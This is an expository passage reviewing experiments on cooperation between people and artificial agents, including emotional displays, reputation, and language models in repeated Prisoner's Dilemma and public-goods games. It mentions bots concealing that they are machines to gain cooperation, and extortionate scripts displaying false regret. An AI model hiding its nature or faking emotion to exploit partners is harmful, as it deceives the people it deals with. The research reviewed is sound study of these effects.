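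When one side of a relationship is reset, the other loses what it invested in the relationship. Suppose building a relationship costs a firm *k* once, then raises its payoff from 1 to 2 every week until the relationship ends. If the other side has a probability *r* of being reset each week, the relationship lasts 1/*r* weeks on average, so it's worth building only if *k* is less than 1/*r*. The firm could reasonably spend up to 100 if resets happen about every hundred weeks, but no more than 5 if they happen every five weeks.

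Copying an AI agent preserves its memory of a relationship but can make its help weaker evidence of commitment. A person's help shows commitment partly because an evening spent helping one friend can't be spent with another. An agent that can run a thousand copies may give each of a thousand partners the same attention. The partners still benefit, but the attention no longer shows that the agent prefers any of them. Copying can also remove the difficulty of switching partners, if a new agent can load conventions that another has already learned.

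Replacement raises the problem of false identity, which Yamagishi and Masafumi Matsuda studied with human traders in 2003. In their online market, as Cheshire and Cook describe it, some traders had only negative ratings and others only positive ones. Negative ratings led to better goods at first, but then traders with bad records took new identities and quality fell. Positive ratings worked better in the long run, because a trader who changed identity lost a good record that had taken time to build.

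An operator with several agents could escape a bad record in the same way, so the result suggests that partners should rely on good records that are hard to earn. Even these records are not fully reliable. In 1999 Kollock described sellers who worked hard to build a trustworthy reputation, arranged a series of large trades, defaulted on all of them and disappeared. With artificial agents, the operator could change the model while keeping the account and its history. The new model might have the old one's complete record of a partner and still treat that partner differently. The partner would discover this only when the new model next stood to gain by defecting.

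## Artificial agents that show emotion to people

If an operator replaces the model behind an AI agent, the agent's record becomes a poor guide to what it will do next. People have a similar problem with strangers, whom they judge partly by their faces. Designers can give machines faces too, and several research groups have tested whether people cooperate more with a machine that looks pleased or sorry at the right moments.

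### How a face changes a choice

Suppose both firms on the lake have just cooperated, and B's owner smiles. She got 2 and could have got 3 by defecting, so the smile suggests that she is content with each firm getting 2. A look of regret would suggest that she wishes she had defected. If she had instead defected while A cooperated, regret would suggest that she wants to cooperate, and joy that she would gladly exploit A again.

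Psychologists call the judgement behind an emotion an appraisal, which is how a person assesses an event given what they want. An observer who knows the outcome and sees the emotion can therefore infer what the person wanted. In 2014 Celso de Melo, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues found that participants in the Prisoner's Dilemma inferred from a partner's expressions how the partner had appraised the last outcome, and from that how likely the partner was to cooperate in future.

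A partner's smile could change whether a player cooperates. Suppose half of all partners will cooperate next time and half will defect, and that after mutual cooperation 80 per cent of the future cooperators smile, as do 30 per cent of the future defectors. Someone who sees a smile should then raise their estimate of the probability of cooperation from 50 to 73 per cent. A selfish player who meets the partner only once will still defect, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. But a player with the guilt-like dislike of inequality described earlier (β = 1/2) cooperates when the partner is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate, so the smile moves that player from defection to cooperation. It can also change the choice of a selfish player who expects many more rounds, because cooperating then gives a higher payoff if the partner reciprocates.

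### Why people cooperate less with machines

In many experiments, people cooperate less with a partner they believe to be artificial than with one they believe to be human. Designers of expressive machines hope to overcome this difference, which Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) call the "machine penalty" in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*.

Mistrust doesn't explain very well why people cooperate less with machines than with other people. In 2021 Jurgis Karpus and colleagues compared human and AI partners in nine experiments with several kinds of social dilemma. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person, but they returned its cooperation less and exploited it more. De Melo and colleagues reported in 2016 that people feel little guilt about exploiting machines. On the lake, suppose that defecting against a person feels as bad to someone as losing 1.5, but defecting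 against a machine feels only as bad as losing 0.5. They will cooperate with the person and defect against the machine, even if both partners are certain to cooperate.

If a friendly face only makes a machine seem more cooperative, someone who plays with the machine once and feels no guilt about defecting has no more reason to cooperate. The face can do more if the game is repeated, or if it makes people feel worse about defecting.

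Another approach is to hide the fact that the partner is a machine. Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues studied this in 2019 by having participants play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a person or a bot and telling them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when participants knew they were bots. This gives operators an incentive to conceal that a bot is a machine.

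Cooperating less with a machine than with a person isn't always prejudice. If the machine plays for no one, a person who cooperates with it gives up 1 point to produce 2 points that no one collects, so cooperating has no external effect on anyone's welfare. This reasoning does not apply to a machine that acts for a person or a firm.

The penalty isn't universal either. *The Emotional Dilemma* (Becker, Rueda and colleagues, 2023) cites one study in which people cooperated more with robots than with other people in a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, and another in which they trusted robots more with their coins. Yasseri and colleagues conclude that AI doesn't consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation. They also cite 2025 experiments by Kinga Makovi and colleagues in which rewards and punishments reduced people's bias against partners they thought were machines.

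### Smiles from a partner that reciprocates

de Melo and Terada (2019), in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, tested displays and the machine penalty together. They recruited 468 people in the United States and 477 in Japan to play 20 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma for tickets in a lottery worth about $30. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3. Each player therefore got 5 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected, a smaller difference relative to the cost than on the lake.

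Participants believed that their partner was either another participant or an autonomous machine, but they all played against the same program, which defected in the first round and then played tit-for-tat. The partner appeared as an animated face, typical of either the United States or Japan. In the cooperative pattern of emotion, the face showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the participant. In the competitive pattern, it showed regret after mutual cooperation and joy after exploitation. In both patterns it showed sadness after mutual defection. In a third condition the face stayed neutral. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which participants cooperated.

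| Partner's display | Face from another culture | Face from the participant's own culture |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 45.4 | 45.6 |
| Neutral | 38.6 | 37.4 |
| Competitive | 29.3 | 29.0 |

The cooperative and competitive patterns clearly differed, by about 16 points. But neither differed significantly from the neutral face, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the smiling partner's gain and how much from the gloating partner's loss.

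When the face came from another culture, participants cooperated in 41.2 per cent of rounds with supposed humans and 34.5 per cent with supposed machines. This gap appeared with neutral and competitive displays but was not significant with cooperative ones. When the face came from the participant's own culture, the gap was not significant overall. De Melo and Terada conclude that a cooperative display can override the bias against machines, and that a sign of shared culture can reduce it.

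The first conclusion rests on only about 135 people, too few to rule out a gap of the usual size. The second is harder to interpret because, when the face was neutral, participants tended to cooperate more with people from the other culture than with people from their own, perhaps to avoid seeming prejudiced. This extra generosity towards foreign-looking people may explain part of the apparent penalty for foreign-looking machines.

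### Regret from an exploiter

Tit-for-tat is a fair partner, so de Melo and Terada (2020) tested whether a friendly face would also help an unfair one. In *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, 321 people played 20 rounds against a generous or an extortionate program that they believed was another person. Mutual cooperation earned each player 5 points and mutual defection 3, while a lone defector got 7 and a lone cooperator 2.

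The generous program always cooperated after the participant had cooperated, and sometimes after a defection. The extortionate program defected in the first round and whenever the participant had just defected. If the participant had just cooperated, the program cooperated 69 per cent of the time when it had also cooperated in that round, and 54 per cent of the time when it had defected. Against someone who always cooperates, it cooperates in about 64 per cent of rounds in the long run. The person then averages 3.9 points a round and the program 5.7. The person would earn only 3 by always defecting, so cooperating is still worthwhile, but the program gets three-quarters of the combined gain over mutual defection.

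The program's strategy changed people's cooperation by roughly 31 percentage points, and its facial expressions changed it by roughly 10. Participants cooperated more with the generous program when its expressions were cooperative, but expressions made no detectable difference with the extortionate program.

de Melo and Terada suggest that participants did not believe the extortionist's expressions. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the generous partner's emotions 4.9 for genuineness and the extortionist's 4.0. The difference came from the cooperative displays, since people found competitive displays equally genuine from both. This makes sense, because with the cooperative display an extortionist facing a steady cooperator would look sorry in over a third of rounds and yet keep defecting.

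Another possible explanation is that an extortionist's behaviour may leave so little doubt about its intentions that people don't need its face to judge them. Participants facing the extortionist also had fewer chances to see the difference between the two displays, because they defected more often and the displays were identical in every round in which they defected. It is also not certain that the face mattered more with the generous program, since the standard test of that difference fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.068). A second test was highly significant, but it compared the generous, cooperative-looking partner with the other three kinds, and generosity alone would have produced much of that result.

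Displays can also affect how a machine's next partners treat it. In *Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations*, de Melo, Terada and Santos (2021) paired each of 711 people with a partner who had a good, bad or unknown reputation, supposedly based on a questionnaire. The partner then played 20 rounds, either generously or extortionately, with a cooperative, neutral or competitive display. In this experiment, people cooperated significantly more when the display was cooperative than when it was neutral or competitive. The partner's strategy again had by far the largest effect, and the display had about as much effect as the initial reputation.

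After the game, participants rated how likely the partner was to compete or cooperate. Extortionists with a good reputation kept it if they had shown cooperative emotions. Partners with a bad reputation could earn a good one by playing generously, but only if they also showed cooperative emotions. These patterns come from testing each combination of conditions separately, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison between displays. Showing cooperative emotions may therefore help an extortionist more with future partners than with its current one, if those future partners hear a favourable report and have not yet seen it play. In *Evolution of indirect reciprocity under emotion expression*, Correia da Fonseca, de Melo and colleagues (2025) studied how such displays affect the evolution of reputation-based cooperation. The next section covers a 2026 experiment in which de Melo, Feng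 and colleagues repeated the 20-round design with language models in place of the human participants.

### Expressive agents that gained little or nothing

Other designs have been less successful. *Improving Humanness of Virtual Agents and Users' Cooperation through Emotions* (Ghafurian, Budnarain and Hoey, 2019) used the same payoffs as the lake game. In each of 25 rounds, a participant and a virtual woman called Aria each chose to give two coins to the other or take one. The participant also chose an emoji to show Aria.

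Aria's emotions were based on a psychological theory of appraisal that derives 20 emotions from events and actions. If both players gave, for example, the rules produced joy at her coins, admiration for the participant and hope for the next round. If she gave and the participant took, they produced distress and reproach. If the participant took but chose a regretful emoji, they produced distress without reproach, and hope that things would improve. Aria showed one of these emotions through her face and a short spoken sentence. In two comparison groups, she showed either random emotions or none. In every group, she took only after the participant had taken twice in a row.

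Among the 117 participants, those who saw the meaningful emotions cooperated in about 3.7 more rounds than those who saw random ones, but did not cooperate significantly more than those who saw no emotion. The experiment suggests that inappropriate expressions reduce cooperation, but not that appropriate ones work better than none. Participants found the agent with meaningful emotions more human-like, and they enjoyed the game more when Aria seemed warm and emotional. However, participants more inclined to see human qualities in machines and other non-human things cooperated less.

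Becker and colleagues found that people cooperated less with a robot that showed emotion. Participants sat opposite NICO, a child-sized humanoid robot, and played 16 rounds of a game in which each player entrusted between one and ten coins to the other. A player who received coins could keep them or return them, in which case the owner got double. The robot returned the coins in every round except the eighth. One version of the robot reacted to the participant's choice with a happy or sad face, gestures and exclamations such as "Hooray!", while the other commented without emotion.

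Participants returned the coins 71 per cent of the time with the emotional robot and 82 per cent with the neutral one. They also entrusted slightly fewer coins to the emotional robot and reported more anxiety. Becker and colleagues suggest that human-like behaviour made the robot seem less predictable, whereas people may have expected a neutral robot to follow a fixed program.

The result is less certain than it looks, because the analysis included only 41 people. The tests appear to have treated each person's 16 decisions as if they came from 16 different people, which would make the difference seem more reliable than it is. The robot's emotions also depended only on what the participant did. If it followed that rule in round eight, a participant who had just returned the robot's coins saw it look happy after keeping theirs. De Melo and Terada used that expression for an exploiter. However,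 the robot also said that it had perhaps tried too hard to maximise its coins.

Earlier experiments with robots also had conflicting results. Becker and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which a humanoid robot's expressions encouraged cooperation, and a 2022 study in which a robot's sadness or anger had no effect. The safest conclusion seems to be that an expression helps when people can learn something useful from it about the partner's aims, and that making a machine more emotional in general does not reliably help.

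### Machines that act for someone else

A machine that negotiates for a firm passes its gains and losses on to people, so we might expect people to treat it as they would treat its owner. In *Do As I Say, Not As I Do*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch tested this in 2016 with 194 participants, who each divided 20 lottery tickets with a partner. The study used two games. In the ultimatum game, both sides lose their tickets if the partner rejects the offer. In the other game, only the partner lost tickets, so the participant had no reason to fear a rejection.

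Participants offered an average of 7.1 tickets to people and 6.3 to agents acting for people. The gap was about the same in both games, so it doesn't seem to come from a belief that agents are less likely to reject a low offer. De Melo and colleagues think participants felt more socially distant from people represented by agents, and suggest reminding participants whom the agent represents.

Acting through an agent had the opposite effect. Participants offered 7.1 tickets when they programmed an agent to make the offer, and 6.3 when they made it themselves. De Melo and colleagues think that people who instruct a representative consider their reputation and the longer term. The experiment did not test this explanation, and the participants were anonymous, so they had no real reputation to protect. If the two effects add up, they nearly cancel when both sides use agents, as both would under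 Krier's proposal for software that bargains on everyone's behalf.

Later studies suggest that acting through a machine doesn't always make people fairer. According to Yasseri and colleagues, it can encourage generosity in some conditions but can also make dishonesty easier, because a machine may carry out an instruction that a human representative would refuse.

### Whether a display deceives

The smiles in these experiments were animations that programs played after certain outcomes. In people, an emotion can be credible because it is hard to fake and changes what they do. But a programmer can easily pair any facial expression with any strategy, as de Melo and Terada did when they made an agent with an extortion strategy show regret.

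An emotional display can mislead people about whether a machine feels anything and still accurately indicate whether it will cooperate, which is what a player needs to know to choose well. The extortionist's display of regret was a poor guide to its future behaviour whether or not it felt anything, although participants do not seem to have been fooled by it.

Whether a smile is informative depends on which machines smile. In the earlier calculation, 80 per cent of cooperative partners smiled, and seeing a smile was enough to convince a player who needed to be two-thirds sure that a partner was cooperative. That works only while fewer than 40 per cent of exploiters smile. If designers make exploiters smile as often as cooperative machines, people learn nothing from a smile and would be right to ignore it, so honest machines lose the benefit too.

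Participants in the 2020 experiment could check the face against the partner's moves, but people can also judge motives from moves alone. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) reports three studies in which 501 participants played the Coin Game with agents that had no faces. Participants rated agents as warmer if the agents' training had taken the other player's reward into account. In one study, 301 people chose whether to play a second game with the same agent or alone, and their impressions of its warmth and competence predicted this choice better than the points they had earned. So a friendly display is most likely to deceive people who have not yet seen the machine act.

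The best argument for expressive machines is that a designer can tie the display to the strategy. For example, a program could show regret only if it will cooperate in the next round. On the lake, this would solve the problem that errors cause for tit-for-tat. If A's filter breaks and A's machine shows regret, B can keep cooperating instead of retaliating.

But the other player needs some reason to believe in the connection. Suppose B forgives every defection that comes with a show of regret. A's operator could then defect every other week and have the machine show regret each time. A would average 2.5 and B only 1, no better than B would do if neither firm ever ran a filter. This could happen even if the program always cooperates in the week after showing regret, so B also has to limit how often it forgives. An outside inspector could test whether the display matches the program's next move,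 but would have to repeat the test whenever the operator changed the program.

This is also a more honest way to deal with the machine penalty than pretending to be human. De Melo and Terada reject concealment because people increasingly expect algorithms to be transparent. A machine could say it is a machine and still use an expression to show what it will do next. Some people would probably still think it felt regret, and might make sacrifices out of sympathy that they would not make in response to a written statement of its next move. An experiment could measure this by comparing how people respond to the face and to a plain message containing the same information.

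## What language-model agents do in social dilemmas

In October 2026, de Melo and colleagues reported an experiment in which language models replaced the people in the 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma with reputations and facial expressions. The payoffs matched those in de Melo and Terada's 2020 experiment, with 5 points each for mutual cooperation and 3 each for mutual defection. The models played against a script, though the prompt described their partner as a participant from an online pool.

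### Twenty rounds against a scripted partner

Before the first round, the model read that a questionnaire had shown its partner to be cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about the partner. The partner, a script, then played either a generous or an extortionate strategy. After each round, the model received an uncaptioned picture of the partner's face. As in the experiments with people, a cooperative face looked sorry after the partner exploited the model, a competitive one looked pleased, and a third stayed neutral.

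De Melo and colleagues first tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which answer without working through a problem first. They then tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which are "reasoning" models that generate intermediate steps before they answer. The older models played 702 games each and the reasoning models 180. All three developers have since released stronger models, which may play differently.

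The older models cooperated in 74.4 per cent of rounds with generous partners. They cooperated in 58.5 per cent of rounds when the partner had a good reputation and 33.4 per cent when it had a bad one. The face had a smaller effect, with 54.6 per cent cooperation after cooperative displays and 43.6 per cent after competitive ones. (The analysis included the people from an earlier experiment as a fourth group, so these averages seem to include them too.)

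The reasoning models cooperated in 91.2 per cent of rounds with generous partners and 17.7 per cent with extortionate ones. Reputation still affected cooperation, which was 61.9 per cent for a good reputation and 41.5 per cent for a bad one. The display had no detectable effect when averaged over the other conditions.

The table shows how much each factor affected each player's cooperation. It reports partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain.

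| | Partner's strategy | Reputation | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.957 | 0.166 | 0.012 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.318 | 0.142 | 0.114 |
| GPT-4o | 0.717 | 0.660 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.954 | 0.385 | 0.009 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.863 | 0.238 | 0.039 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.685 | 0.248 | 0.011 |
| People | 0.183 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

The figures for people are low partly because people differ a lot, while a model plays much the same way each time. Among the older models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash responded strongly to the face, and among the reasoning models, only Gemini 3 Flash had a significant response. So the change between generations is smaller than it looks from the averages, at least for Claude.

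When asked each round how likely the partner was to cooperate next, the reasoning models gave higher estimates after cooperative facial expressions, though their own choices mostly followed the partner's past moves. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described an extortionist's regretful face as encouraging but defected anyway, so that the partner wouldn't think it could keep defecting safely.

De Melo and colleagues asked the reasoning models to explain every decision, but asked the older models for explanations only in a separate, smaller set of games, because asking for an explanation can change behaviour. This difference makes the generations harder to compare, as do differences in the models' size, training data and safety training.

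The reasoning models mostly played something close to tit-for-tat against extortionists without a bad reputation, which probably lowered their scores. Always cooperating with the extortionist from the 2020 experiment earns an average of 3.9 points a round, whereas tit-for-tat soon leads to mutual defection, which earns 3. Retaliating would make sense against an extortionist that might learn to offer better terms, but these extortionists were fixed scripts.

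### The last round, and a game without a dilemma

In the last round, the models had no future cooperation to protect. With generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in all 90 of its last rounds and GPT-5.2 in none. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 23 of 30 when the partner's facial display was cooperative, 22 of 30 when it was neutral and 10 of 30 when it was competitive. The face still seemed to influence one reasoning model, though each combination of conditions had only ten games.

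GPT-5.2 defected even against generous partners it had rated likely to cooperate. Defecting is the best choice for a player who wants only points, since it earns 7 instead of 5. De Melo and colleagues point out that such habits make a model exploitable. Someone who knew they were playing Claude Sonnet 4.6 could cooperate for 19 rounds and defect safely in the last.

To check whether the models understood the payoffs, de Melo and colleagues also used a harmony game, where cooperating is better whatever the partner does. Cooperating earned 8 points if the partner cooperated and 7 if it defected, while defecting earned 7 and 3 respectively. The older models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, and their explanations often mentioned matching the partner. The reasoning models cooperated in every round. At the minimum reasoning effort they still did, except that Claude Sonnet 4.6 defected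 once in an attempt to influence a partner that kept defecting.

Confusion about the payoffs therefore does not explain the reasoning models' high rate of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But six smaller open models, including Gemma 4 and Llama 4, did not reach full cooperation in the harmony game. For models like these, the cooperation rate in a dilemma may partly reflect how well they can calculate the payoffs.

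### Why reasoning models free-ride in other experiments

Other researchers have found that reasoning makes models less cooperative. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2025, by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues and by Li and Shirado, in which reasoning models contributed less to public goods than other models did.

The number of rounds may explain much of the conflict. Over 20 rounds of the lake game against tit-for-tat, a firm gets 22 points by always defecting, 40 by always cooperating, and 41 by cooperating until the last round and then defecting. A model that maximises its own points and calculates correctly will therefore defect in the one-round game and cooperate in the first 19 of the 20 rounds. GPT-5.2 played roughly this way with generous partners. Li and Shirado's games were short, and recent models defected almost every time in one-round games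 in CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark.

The partner matters too. De Melo and colleagues' generous script rewarded every act of cooperation, and there was only one partner to influence. In a public goods game, each agent contributes only a small part of the total, and the others may not respond to it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' agents played such a game repeatedly and could punish one another, so repetition alone does not guarantee cooperation.

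The prompt may also set the agents' goal. Liu and colleagues told their agents to aim for long-term reward, which favours cooperation with a partner who reciprocates. De Melo and colleagues described the game as a choice between investing in a green project and a blue one, to avoid hinting at the approved answer with the word "cooperate". An experiment that describes the same choice as a contribution to the group may get a different result.

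The evidence on how reasoning affects cooperation is still mixed. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) compared 41 open models across six group games and found that the "thinking" versions were no less cooperative on average. But the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. A cleaner test would switch reasoning on and off in the same model, using the same prompt for one-round and repeated games.

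### Longer memory and less cooperation

Repetition helps only if players use their memory well. Liu and colleagues had two or three copies of a model play one of four games for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round. They varied how many past rounds the prompt listed, from none to 80. They tested seven open models, including Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-120B, on each game, giving 28 combinations of model and game.

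In 18 of the 28 combinations, cooperation fell as the models could see more past rounds. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1 per cent of rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma when it could see two past rounds, but in only 20.6 per cent with 80. In a game about trust, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate fell from 51.2 to 9.5 per cent, and its reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or more.

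Tit-for-tat uses only the previous round, so cooperation doesn't require a long record, and a player who has one could ignore the older rounds. The decline must therefore come from how the models use the record.

Liu and colleagues suggest that cooperation declines because an occasional defection provokes retaliation, both remain in the prompt for many rounds, and the model continues the pattern of defection. When they replaced the real history with an invented record of cooperation of the same length, cooperation largely recovered, so length alone did not cause the decline. Removing the written reasoning also often made the decline smaller, so reasoning can reduce cooperation even when another round is almost certain.

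Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning that looked ahead to future rounds, all from a public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points across the four games. They attribute this to forward-looking reasoning, but 98 per cent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

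### Paying to prevent a disaster

A group can also cooperate when it should not. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, everyone loses what they have left with probability *p*.

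Each player keeps 20 if all six pay an equal share of 20, and 40(1 − *p*) on average if nobody pays, so reaching the target is better for the group only if *p* is above one half. At *p* = 0 there is no disaster to prevent, so a player who pays loses money and helps nobody.

Huynh and colleagues first filled each group with six copies of one model and varied the risk from 0 to 100 per cent. For the second column of results, they used neutral wording and told the agent that only its own final cash mattered.

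| Model | Paid at zero risk | Paid at zero risk, told to care only about own cash | Groups reaching the target, all risks | Payoff lost compared with the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% | 80% |

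Four of the five models paid at zero risk, and four paid about the same at every positive risk. Human groups in an earlier experiment reached the target in half their games when the risk was 90 per cent and in none when it was 10 per cent. Strong risk aversion could explain why a model pays its share at 10 per cent, but not why it pays at zero.

Success rates don't show all of the waste. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 always reached the target, but Grok's groups kept contributing afterwards. Qwen3-235B contributed 2 a round for nine rounds and then usually nothing in the tenth, so its groups almost always fell just short.

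Telling the models to care only about their own cash mostly stopped them from paying when there was no risk. With this instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna responded strongly to the size of the risk, paying 7.7 at 10 per cent risk and 20.1 at 90 per cent. The other models apparently distinguished at most between some risk and none.

Huynh and colleagues also had each model play with five scripted partners. When the partners never paid, the target soon became unreachable, yet after that point Qwen3-235B paid another 12.1 units on average and Grok 4.20 another 11.1. The prompt did not show the running total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of these payments.

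Groups that combine models can fail even when one of the models does well with its own copies. If agents split the target exactly equally, a single missed payment leaves the group short. When one Qwen3-235B agent joined five Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Grok agents often made up for such a shortfall by overpaying, although this was wasteful when they played only with their own copies. A developer who tests a model only with copies of itself would miss both effects.

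### Adding agents that always cooperate

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reliably generous agents can improve a group. These agents, called "anchors", were programs that contributed all their wealth in every round. Groups of ten played a ten-round public goods game with zero, one or two anchors. The other members were copies of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. The organiser tripled the contributions and divided the total equally among all ten members, so for each token contributed, the contributor got back 0.3 tokens and the other nine shared 2.7.

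Without anchors, agents at first contributed about 55 per cent of their wealth, and their contributions fell by about 3 percentage points a round. Adding one anchor nearly eliminated the decline, and adding two produced a slight rise. Showing each member's contribution, instead of only the average, helped about as much as adding one anchor.

Hu and colleagues argue that the anchors did not make the other agents more generous. In groups with two anchors, agents contributed less relative to what they predicted the others would contribute. Hu and colleagues call this strategic free-riding, but part of the gap could arise without any change in behaviour. If seven agents contribute 55 per cent and two anchors contribute everything, the average is 65 per cent. An agent that correctly predicts that average and still contributes 55 per cent will look like a free-rider.

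After the ten rounds, each agent played once with nine supposed strangers. Agents that had played with anchors did not contribute significantly more or less than those that hadn't. Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied with a local norm without adopting it. But the test removed both the anchors and the future rounds, so we can't tell which had kept contributions up. Anchors still seem useful while they are present, though someone has to bear their cost.

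### Hundreds of agents

Running hundreds of language models for many rounds is expensive. To reduce the cost, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then convert it into a program. The programs played the games, so the results are about strategies that models write in advance, not choices they make during play.

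In one study, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini generated 9,216 strategies, written as programs. In half the prompts, the models were told to write a strategy that served the group, with words such as "altruistic", and in the other half, one that served the agent, with words such as "selfish". The programs played 20 rounds of three games in groups of up to 256.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude, and tended to copy users whose agents had earned more. The table shows the result after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0 per cent at the lowest possible total payoff and 100 per cent at the highest.

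| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users with group-serving agents, groups of 4 | Users with group-serving agents, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

One reason that large groups do worse is that each contributor loses more. In the public goods game, the organiser doubles each contribution of 1 and divides it among all members. In a group of 4, a contributor gets back 0.5 and so loses 0.5. In a group of 64, a contributor gets back about 0.03 and loses about 0.97. The other members' combined gain also rises, from 1.5 to about 1.97, but proportionally less.

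The other reason is that when users form groups of 4 at random, some groups consist entirely of cooperative agents. These groups do well, and other users copy them. Groups of 64 are almost never entirely cooperative, so selfish agents nearly always have cooperators to exploit.

Huynh and colleagues' results need not contradict this, because they enlarged the population and kept the groups at six, whereas Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups. Huynh and colleagues simulated imitation among agents. When the whole population was a single group of six, the lowest-contributing model spread. In a population of 30, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly its share, spread instead at moderate and high risk. Within a single group, whoever contributes less always earns more than the others, but in a larger population, agents can also compare themselves with members of more successful groups.

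The agents in Willis and colleagues' games were anonymous and saw only how many group members had cooperated in the previous round. They had no reputations or contracts and could not communicate. The results therefore show what may happen when many agents have nothing to support cooperation, but they do not predict what would happen in markets with rules.

### What these games measure

Models can recognise a well-known game even when it is disguised. De Melo and colleagues called the options green and blue projects, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both named tit-for-tat in their explanations. The strategy probably appears many times in their training data. Reasoning models also play the harmony game correctly, which shows that they don't treat every payoff table as a Prisoner's Dilemma, but they may have learned to choose dominant actions from textbooks in their training data.

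Teo (2026) tried to separate recall from calculation in a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, played a ten-round public goods game that researchers had used with people. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it did, as theory predicts. But they did not defect in the last round, even when the prompt pointed it out, and their contributions stayed level or rose, whereas people's declined. Teo concludes that the models recall a response to a kind of game and do not work out what the particular game requires. GPT-5.2 consistently defected in the last round, which suggests that this conclusion does not apply to every newer model.

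Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect agents' behavior more than large changes in the stakes. Huynh and colleagues' prompt contained two phrases that hinted at an equal split. Deleting them raised Qwen3-235B's average payment from 18.4 to 34.7 units, and a different rewording lowered Grok 4.20's from 35.1 to 20.6. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid about 20 in every version. Results from a single prompt are therefore misleading for some models but not others, and an experimenter has to try several prompts to find out which.

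A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice. Huynh and colleagues asked agents in separate calls whether paying a full share or paying nothing would earn more on average. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk, but their payments hardly did. An agent that strongly disliked risk might behave this way, so the gap does not prove that the reasons were false. Experiments that change one thing and observe the effect are better evidence of why a model cooperates than its own explanation. Liu and colleagues ran such an experiment when they replaced the history.

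### Whether games predict teamwork

Even an artificial game would be useful if it predicted how well agents work together. Kumar and colleagues tested this with their 41 open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). After the games, copies of each model worked in four successive teams on a scientific task, such as finding sudden changes in data on animal populations. The teams shared one budget and had to produce a report. Another language model scored each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

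The table shows how the scores changed when a model's average behaviour in a game was one standard deviation higher, controlling for the model's size and its results on several ability tests.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort when the least effort sets the group's result | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| More taken from a shared pool to improve one's own work | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
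| More taken from a shared resource | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| More taken from the same resource when members can punish | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| More given to the group's public good | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| More paid to prevent a collective loss | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative behaviour in games predicts teamwork. Their most consistent result, in the second row, is that models that took more from the shared pool produced worse reports on all three measures. But taking less is not always cooperative in that game, because agents need tokens from the pool to do good work and each group's output depends on the quality of every member's work. Both groups succeed if all ten players take 6 tokens and fail if all take 5.

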